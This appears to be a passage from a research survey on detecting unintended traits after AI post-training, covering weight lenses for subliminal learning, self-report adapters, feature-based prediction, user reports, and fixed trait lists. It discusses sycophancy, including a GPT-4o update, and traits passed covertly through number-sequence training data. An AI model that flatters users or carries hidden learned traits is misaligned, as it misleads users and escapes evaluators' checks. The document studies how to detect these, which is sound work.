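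Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, try to read the name of a trait from the change in a model's weights. Their "weight lens" represents each candidate word as a direction in the model's internal activations, then measures how much the weight change writes along that direction:

score of word w = sum over the changed weight matrices of |direction of w × weight change|²

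The researchers tested 30 student models that had trained only on number sequences from teacher models with a favorite animal or color. When the lens ranked 12,688 English words, the correct one came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten". With a choice of 30 animals or colors, the lens put the correct one first for 25 students, while the students' own answer probabilities did so for at most 17.

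Every student has a top-ranked word, even a student with no trait to find, so this method also needs controls. The researchers compared each student's scores with those of ten neutral students. This comparison perfectly separated students with a trait from those without one when the candidates were the English words, and almost perfectly when they were the 30 animals or colors.

These results are impressive, but they cover an easy case in which each student had learned one simple concept through a small adapter. A company's post-training changes many traits at once, and a trait such as telling users what they want to hear has no single obvious word. The 12,688 words are also a trait pool, though much larger than usual.

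In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own safety has changed. They ran 213 publicly available fine-tuned models on 1,523 safety prompts and used the measured changes as the correct answers, which gives the self-reports a basis in behavior that ordinary questionnaires lack. The adapter worked to some extent on models and safety categories it had not trained on. But the correct answers covered only compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, so this method also relies on a fixed list.

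Developers can also look for side effects before training. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more common in a dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those features. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90 percent of the variance in the actual changes. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompts, they explained 58 percent. The method is therefore weaker for habits that appear only with certain kinds of prompts, which random sampling is also likely to miss.

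### User reports

Users send far more prompts than any test includes, so some users will encounter even a very rare habit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) says that developers typically see the full range of failures only after release, when many different people use the model. The paper offers a search tool, SURF, for finding failures earlier, but the search starts from a written description of the failure, so somebody must already suspect it.

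User reports come too late to prevent the first harm. Users are also more likely to report what annoys them, and those in the A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A user who sees only their own conversations may mistake a widespread habit for a one-off, and can't report an assumption that the model never states. Complaint counts don't show how common a habit is, because the people who complain are not a random sample of users.

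### The case for a fixed list

Even with these methods, evaluators still need a fixed list. If the traits have different names and scales at each release, nobody can plot a trend or compare two companies' models. Findeis and colleagues could follow three model families for a year because they asked the same 40 questions about each. A list chosen in advance also makes it harder for a developer to report only the flattering changes.

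Two tools can score the same traits differently. When Findeis and colleagues used VibeCheck to score ten of their own traits, the results had the same sign as those from their tool, Feedback Forensics, for eight. The exceptions were "more verbose" and "more concise", for which Feedback Forensics gave strengths of 0.23 and −0.25 and VibeCheck gave scores close to zero.

Developers can use an open-ended search to find traits to add to the list. They should check each trait on new prompts, because the search selected it for differing between models on the original ones. If the difference appears again, they can add the trait to the list and score earlier models' saved responses for it.
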